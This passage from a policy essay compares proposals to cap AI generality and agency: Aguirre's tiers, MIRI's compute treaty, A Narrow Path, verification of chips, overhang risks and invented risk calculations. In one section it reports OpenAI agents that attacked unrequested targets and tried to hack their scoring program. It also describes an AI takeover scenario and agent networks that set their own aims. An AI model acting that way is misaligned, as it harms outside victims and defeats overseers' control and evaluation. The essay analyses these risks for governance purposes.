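Aguirre would regulate most strictly the systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In his scheme, a system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. A strongly general system has a wide scope, is competent at tasks it wasn't trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

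| Tier | What puts a system there | Conditions on training | Conditions on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
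| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Ban | Ban |

Aguirre wants to "close the Gates" to AGI, but his table would allow a system that is strong in all three properties if it met the conditions in tier 3. He thinks nobody knows how to meet those conditions with current methods, so for now the tier would work as a ban. Only the limits on computation apply without exception, and international agreement could raise them. The limit on computing speed is equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip. It applies to whole systems of connected models, so it would restrict large teams of agents as well as large single models.

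Because regulation is slow (the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force), Aguirre would start with *strict liability* for systems strong in all three properties. A victim would have to show only that the system caused the harm, not that anyone was careless, as is the case with explosives. The companies responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. The ordinary rules would apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

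Liability gives companies a financial reason to limit their systems. The insurer that dropped its £5 check, for example, would keep it if it had to pay for the harm its errors did to other people. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so liability is a much weaker deterrent against catastrophes. Aguirre accepts that preventing large-scale harm will take regulation.

### The draft treaty from MIRI

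A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The idea of a worldwide limit on computation is older. *Taking control* (2023) had already proposed one, along with a multinational body to enforce it. The MIRI draft fills in the rules:

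- **Above 10^24 operations**, it bans new training runs. For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10^23 operations.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, a developer must hand over its code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Below 10^22**, nobody needs permission.
- **Chips** with more combined computing power than 16 H100s must be in declared sites that inspectors can monitor.

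Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a developer could not practically break the ban with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size. The training limit of 10^24 operations is 1,000 times lower than Aguirre's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and the drafters estimated that between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models.

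The treaty permits and encourages research on narrow applications such as drug discovery, provided the research does not advance general abilities. Narrow systems above 10^24 operations would not be exempt from the limit automatically, but the treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and anything else it judged safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

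The drafters would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### A Narrow Path and the superintelligence statement

*A Narrow Path* is a plan by the nonprofit ControlAI to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass laws against AI that people cannot control, then create international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing those laws, and finally develop the science needed to build powerful AI safely. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own because a single international body would run all frontier development.

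One of ControlAI's proposed rules would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. To spare ordinary software, the rule applies only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by a human programmer. A reader objected that this still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. The definition also doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones, since developers use optimization to train protein models and Go programs too.

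The shortest proposal has the most support. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper, about 68,000 people had signed by late 2025.

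The statement shows that a ban can win support from people who agree on little else. But it gives inspectors nothing to measure, and it would not restrict any system short of superintelligence, however general or agentic. *From Slaves to Synths?* also considers laws against systems capable of unrestricted self-learning, self-replication or forming their own goals, which would come closer to a cap on agency. It concludes that prohibition offers "moral clarity but practical difficulty".

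### A protein model and a chatbot under the same limits

Computation is a rough guide to a system's ability and a poor guide to its generality. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold needed about one 100,000th of the computation that went into GPT-4. He wrote in March 2025 that no model had yet reached 10^27 operations, so AlphaFold must have taken fewer than 10^22. The treaty would not even require monitoring for a system of that size.

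The limits work less well for a very large narrow system or a small general one. The two models below are hypothetical. The small general model is distilled from a large language model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train.

| | Large protein model | Small general model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Protein sequences and shapes | A larger model's answers on every subject |
| Operations in its own training | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^21 |
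| Operations including the teacher's | 2 × 10^24 | About 5 × 10^24 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Ban, unless officials exempt it | No permission needed |
| Aguirre's tiers | Tier 1 | Tier 1, 2 or 3, depending on its skill and autonomy |

The treaty would block the protein model and allow the chatbot, the reverse of what a cap on generality should do. It counts only the operations used to train the student model itself, and it lets people keep running the older model that supplies the answers.

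Aguirre closes this gap by adding the teacher's computation to the student's. If the treaty counted the same way, the small model would exceed the limit about fivefold. But inspectors would then need to know where all the training data came from. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI systems, and Aguirre stops counting wherever a person has significantly changed the material. Tracing the origin and editing of a billion web pages would be hopeless without reliable records, so the method suits deliberate distillation better than ordinary pretraining.

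Aguirre's categories also have odd results. He classes MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in tier 2, alongside a chatbot with expert knowledge of many subjects, although each network MuZero's training produces plays only one game. A narrow, passive expert system for virology would be in tier 1, but Aguirre suggests moving such a system to a higher tier because of what it could do.

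The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term *governance misspecification* for legal rules that fail to match their purpose, and discusses compute thresholds as a possible example. Similarly, the goal the CoinRun agent learned did not match the one its designers intended.

A better rule would use computation to decide which training runs to inspect, and training data to decide which of those are narrow. The treaty already gives inspectors the code and data for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. They could confirm that a protein model had learned only from sequences and shapes, which is good evidence that its abilities will stay narrow. They could then approve a larger run on the same kind of data without predicting everything the model might do. They would still have to judge separately whether a narrow system was dangerous, as a model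 that designs viruses would be.

### An adviser that a customer turns into an agent

Suppose a company sells a general language model as a legal adviser that only answers questions. A property firm buys access and writes a short program that passes tenants' emails to the model, sends the model's replies to the tenants, and keeps asking the model for the next step until each dispute is over. The firm now has an agent, although nobody has changed the model's weights.

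The MIRI treaty would not apply to what the firm did. It restricts training and research, and its definition of controlled methods excludes those that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. It could prevent a more capable adviser from being built, but it does not cap agency itself.

Aguirre's definition counts what somebody could easily make a system do, so the adviser was strongly autonomous all along. A regulator who judged autonomy by the product on sale would class the same model as passive at first and later as part of an agent. Aguirre's approach is right, given how little code it takes to build an agent. But if almost any capable chat model can easily be made into an agent, almost all of them belong in tier 3, which leaves few of the general, capable and passive systems that Aguirre hopes companies will build.

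He concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems with little ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. But he also listed GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, a classification that depends heavily on the scaffolding available at the time.

Regulators would need to quantify "easily." They could give a team of testers two weeks and $50,000 to turn each model into an agent, then record the longest task it completes. A model that stayed below a set limit would keep its passive status. Regulators would have to repeat the test as scaffolding improved, so a model could lose its status years after release even if it had not changed. That would cause problems for a company whose customers already relied on the model, and if anyone could download the weights,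 no one could recall it.

### What the law does now

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models but doesn't forbid generality. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the European Commission is the sole enforcer of these rules. Aguirre complained in 2025 that the Act exempted military AI, left AGI and superintelligence off its list of unacceptable risks, and could do little to stop a company from developing such systems outside Europe.

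The Act also separates models from the systems that people build with them, which can leave gaps. Companies must report serious incidents, but the Act's definition of one focuses on systems, so the Commission had to explain in guidelines that it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches of a model. The same division applies to the legal adviser, since one company supplied the model and another assembled the agent.

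In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it emphasized biological capabilities. The government has since rescinded the order.

The treaty proposals of 2026 focus on limiting computation. Scher and colleagues presented their draft at a conference that year, but acknowledged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign it. Finke (2026) assumes a similar limit in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and examines how states would eventually lift it. Neither proposal limits agency directly.

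### Whether rivals would cheat

General agents are so valuable that any company or state that followed a cap would worry about losing ground to those that didn't. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So each side would want proof that the other was complying.

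Supporters of a cap reply that AI chips are much easier to control than software. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Chips that owners already have are harder to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is difficult to hide because of its size and electricity use, and the MIRI drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They say that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, yet their own proposed limit is 16. They would also use sales records, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

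Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slower cables could prevent such training while still allowing operators to run models. Inspectors could also rerun part of the work an operator had declared and check that the results matched. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

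Aguirre expects enforcement to be much less intrusive. He argues that current chips already have the security features needed for a first version of built-in controls, similar to those that let a phone's owner lock it remotely. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, and could be blocked from connecting to chips outside an approved list. Scher and colleagues reply that an owner could decline to install the update that adds these controls, and that inspectors must know where the chips are before they can trust any such mechanism. MIRI's drafters expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

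The two sides disagree partly because they want to enforce different limits. Someone secretly performing Aguirre's 10^27 operations in two years would need about 16,000 H100s, instead of the 16 needed at the lower limit, and a cluster that size is hard to conceal. But the higher limit would also permit far more capable systems. Aguirre admits that a limit on computation is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low, so he adds liability and tiers.

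Exemptions for narrow systems make cheating easier. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) points out that if narrow training runs are legal, monitors must be able to confirm that no other runs are taking place. A laboratory could declare a protein model and train a language model instead. Rerunning part of the training would probably expose this, but only if inspectors could see the data, and states may refuse to let rivals into military data centres.

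### Training methods that need less computation

A fixed limit also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues put the historical improvement at about threefold a year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A system that takes 10^27 operations today would fit under a limit of 10^24 in a little over six years at the lower rate, or in less than two at the higher rate.

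Finke assumes that limiting computation alone would not stop AI from advancing. The MIRI treaty would also ban research on better general training methods, on training across scattered clusters, and on more efficient chips. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

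Advances in AI may soon invalidate that argument. Barnett notes that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do the research. The treaty lets people keep running existing models because its drafters judged in August 2025 that these could not yet do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Since then, general models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a government would have to reassess that judgement before signing.

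If a model could do such research, inspectors would have to watch how people used it as well as how developers trained new ones. That is much harder, because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few. No state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, since even the largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett concludes that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI before anyone trains such a model.

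### Leaving the agreement

States can also leave openly. Finke expects the main penalty for breaking the agreement to be a loss of reputation, unless signatories can switch off one another's chips. He thinks states would be more willing to sign if they could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. He recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

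The agreement also needs a way to end when it has done its job. Finke found that none of the comparable treaties he surveyed, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely go further. A precise test for ending the agreement, such as a date, is easy to verify but may have little to do with safety, while a test of whether alignment research has succeeded would be open to dispute.

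Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrent that does not depend on a treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate AI, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening retaliation. This would require less trust than inspections. But a state would still have to find out what a rival's data centre was training, or it might attack one that was only training a model to predict protein structures.

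## What a working cap would and would not protect against

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups, which IISD, a policy institute, summarises as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. Supporters of a cap mainly want to prevent loss of control. Even if states agreed on a cap and nobody cheated, it would do less about malicious use and effects on society, and could make some of those dangers worse.

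### The danger a cap removes

A cap that holds removes the danger of an AI system that pursues its own aims across many fields. A mild version of this has already happened. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that in 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was scoring them. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

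A cap on either generality or agency would have prevented this attack. A protein model has learned nothing about computer networks, and a predictor that only answers questions can describe an attack but cannot launch one.

Ball also reports that Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 were premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks. Those models were already general, so his account gives some support to capping agency specifically. But they were also weaker than later models at nearly everything, which may explain much of why they were less dangerous.

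### Narrow systems in harmful hands

The best-known case of a narrow system turned to harm was meant as a warning. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the 2022 article in which his company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, described the experiment. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to a conference to explain how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's program for proposing new molecules normally rewarded a molecule for acting on a disease target and penalised it for predicted toxicity. The team changed the scoring to reward toxicity too.

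In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the company's model predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The team withheld details of the method and didn't make any of the molecules.

Neither kind of cap would forbid this program, because it did one job, had no access to the outside world and had no goals of its own. The harmful aim came entirely from the people who set the scoring.

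The experiment is stronger evidence that people can misuse such software than that they can make weapons with it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, points out that it showed how easily someone could redirect the program, not that the molecules were toxic. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agrees that people can misuse such software but thinks a real threat is very unlikely. A usable weapon must be practical to manufacture and store, and toxicity models don't predict that. Anyone able to make a new nerve agent could also use an old one instead. Existing antidotes would work on new agents that affect the body in the same way.

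His reassurance covers chemical weapons, which do not spread from person to person. Biology is more worrying. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that an assessment of 57 leading tools rated 13 of them (23 per cent) "Red", its category for high concern, and another 15 "Amber". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same percentage for tools with high potential for misuse, and adds that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. It also reports that only 3 per cent of 375 tools in another survey had any safeguards.

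NTI's *Risky Business* notes that these tools, being narrow, need less computing power than large language models. Limits on computation are therefore likely to miss them, so the narrowness that makes them acceptable under a cap also helps them escape notice.

A cap would still reduce misuse by limiting the help that untrained people can get with biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that general agents and biological tools may together create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. Many of the tools are hard to use without training, and a general agent can supply much of the missing expertise. A strict cap on generality would take that help away. A cap on agency would remove only part of it, since a general system that only answers questions could still explain things to a beginner. Experts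 could still use the tools under either cap, so governments would need separate controls on access to the tools and on the laboratories that make DNA to order.

### Narrow systems joined together

AI systems that each stay within a cap may exceed it when they work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *patchwork AGI* for a network of limited agents that can jointly do what a general system could. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first divides the work and writes up the results, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth analyses the trends.

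A network of connected agents could become general without anyone intending it. Companies may connect agents simply because cheap specialists are better value than a powerful general model. Tomašev and colleagues fear that people might not notice the change, since no single system would have passed a test for generality.

Combining specialists works only if they are reliable enough. *Raven* (2026), a paper on software that assigns work to specialist agents, gives conditions under which a group can solve tasks that no member can reliably solve alone with the same resources. The members' abilities must complement one another, each must be able to use the work handed to it, and errors in planning and execution must stay within limits. Because of the last condition, progress can look sudden. If a job passes through ten specialists that each get their part right 95 per cent of the time, and their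 errors are independent, the whole job succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If each improves to 99 per cent, the job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, though testing the specialists one by one would show only small improvements.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes building general ability from specialist models. The system would divide a user's request among them and gain new abilities as people add specialists, such as an expert on customs rules.

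The danger from combining specialist systems is smaller if the cap limits what systems can do, not just what they are for. Most of the "specialists" in these examples are language models with different tools and instructions, so a strict cap on generality would forbid them. A chess engine, a weather model and a protein model can't do much together without a coordinator that can understand a request, break it into parts and interpret the results. That coordinator has to be broad, which gives inspectors something to look for. Drexler's AI services also depend on such a coordinator.

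A person could coordinate several capped systems, but then the person chooses the aims. Tomašev and colleagues describe a more troubling arrangement in which a network of agents sets the aims and hires people for occasional narrow tasks. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

### Advice that nobody can check

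A cap on agency leaves people to act, and they may follow advice they can't evaluate. The heise news article *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the international report, mentions early findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Those findings concern everyday use, so they don't show how a government would treat a system that had been right for years.

Good advice can create a danger if everybody takes it from the same source. If 30 central banks each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging inflation badly in a given year, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least half of them go wrong in the same year is less than one in 10 million. If they all rely on one oracle that is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, each bank makes fewer mistakes, but all 30 make the same mistake in one year out of 50 on average.

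In this scenario, the cap works as intended and no one loses control to a machine with aims of its own. A strict cap on generality would reduce the problem, because people would consult different narrow systems for different decisions. A cap that allowed general oracles could make it worse, because those oracles would be the most capable systems anyone could legally use.

### The overhang argument

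The dangers above arise while the cap is in force. Another could build up during those years and appear only when the cap ends.

A cap on agency could create an *overhang*, an unused stock of ability that a later agent could draw on. Without a cap, the first agents with troublesome aims would probably plan poorly and fail in visible ways, and people could learn from those failures. Under a cap, developers would keep improving systems that forecast, plan and write code on request. Anyone who then built an agent, by breaking the cap or after it lapsed, could connect it to all of these systems immediately. Tools that plan about as well as a person add little to what people can already do, but they add a great deal to an agent that plans badly.

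Some people conclude that, instead of capping agency, developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that the first dangerous agents arrive while there is less for them to use.

The argument is strongest against a cap that permits general predictors, because someone can turn a predictor into an agent with a little scaffolding. It is weaker against a strict cap on generality, because an agent would need broad competence to use a thousand narrow programs, and its builder would have to develop that competence first. The chips needed to develop it might still have accumulated, unless the agreement limited them too.

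The main reply is that defences improve in the same period. Axios quotes Altman as saying that developers may need to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise wants slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Neither was proposing a cap, but the same reasoning applies to one. Tools that find security holes let companies repair them before any agent can exploit them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening of DNA orders can now catch some dangerous sequences that AI has disguised, though the methods need constant updating.

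Such defences would matter even in extreme scenarios. In Yudkowsky's usual illustration of an AI takeover, the system begins by emailing DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order. Screening those orders would make that step harder, although he presents the story only as a minimum for what a superintelligence could do and expects it to find a better method.

Whether the cap helps depends on what people do with the time it provides. Tools can find a flaw in a hospital's software, but somebody still has to install the repair. If governments and companies treat the cap as a solution and neglect defences, the first agent will have far better tools in a world that is little better defended.

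### Whether weak systems can end the danger

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a system weak enough to be safe does nothing to stop other people from building a dangerous one. He expects that two years after the leading AI developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too.

He therefore thinks the first developers of powerful AI would have to use it for some act that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned system. He illustrates the scale required with the example of destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, which he does not recommend. A system able to do that could also kill everyone, so its developers would have to solve alignment first. He denies that any *pivotal weak use* exists, meaning something that a system weak enough to be safe could do to end the danger. He argues that if one existed, people could probably do it now without AI, but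 they can't because their opponents are about as capable as they are.

This is a good argument against a single company that hopes building narrow systems will be enough. It does not apply in the same way to a cap agreed between states, because the cap would be enforced through inspectors, sales records and checks on chips, without needing AI. Governments can also do together what no developer can do alone, since the opponents in Yudkowsky's argument would be parties to the agreement.

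Yudkowsky writes that joint restraint only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. The treaty by Scher and colleagues aims for roughly such a halt. The remaining dispute is over whether enough states would sign and how long they would comply. Proposals are getting more specific. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research.

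Capped systems would help indirectly, because governments would find it easier to keep delaying general AI if narrow tools delivered many of the medical benefits people expect from it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The expected risk with a cap is

H × R_cap + (1 − H) × R_fail

where H is the chance that the cap holds, R_cap is the risk of catastrophe if it does, and R_fail is the risk if it breaks down. The cap helps if the result is lower than the risk without one, which the table puts at 20 per cent. All the figures are invented.

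| Case | Chance the cap holds | Risk if it holds | Risk if it fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | – | – | 20% |
| Basic case | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Nothing dangerous remains under the cap | 50% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| The cap is more likely to hold | 75% | 5% | 20% | 8.75% |
| An overhang builds up | 50% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| An overhang builds up and the cap is fragile | 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% |

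For anyone designing a cap, the chance that it holds matters most. Raising that chance from 50 to 67 per cent lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points from the basic case, as much as removing every danger that remains under the cap, including all misuse and bad advice.

The risk without a cap matters more when deciding whether to support one at all. If that risk were 6 per cent instead of 20, with the same 6 per cent risk after a failure, the basic cap would lower it by only half a percentage point, and a five-year delay to medical treatments could outweigh that. The decision therefore depends on the risk of loss of control, about which experts disagree widely.

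The last row shows that a fragile cap can do more harm than good. If an overhang makes failure 50% more dangerous, a cap with an even chance of holding is still worthwhile, but people would be safer without a cap that has only a one-in-five chance.

### A cap that only some developers keep

A cap that four out of five leading developers observe would remove nearly four fifths of the danger if each developer ran its own separate risk of an accident. Five independent risks of about 4.4 per cent combine to give about a 20 per cent chance of at least one accident, and if four developers stopped, 4.4 per cent would remain.

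But the developers' risks are probably not independent. They use similar methods, and if nobody knows how to align a very capable agent, the fifth developer doesn't either. One dangerous system is enough to cause the harm, so if the danger depends mainly on whether anyone builds one, the four that stop only delay it. The delay may be shorter than they hope, since their customers and investors may go to the fifth. If the delay is six months, and each year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point (a figure invented for illustration), the risk falls from 20 to 19.5 per cent. It would rise if the fifth developer were also the most careless.

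Current attempts at restraint can produce only small delays. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. He estimates that making every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months. These measures are slowdowns rather than caps, but a partial cap would face the same problem, because rivals and other projects would continue.

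According to Lifland, Amodei thinks a halt is undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. He still wants the United States to pause first, in part to show China that it is serious. On the invented figures, a cap that everyone kept would lower the risk by 15 points, so if that signal raised the chance of such a cap by only 10 percentage points, it would lower the expected risk by 1.5 points, three times as much as the six-month delay.
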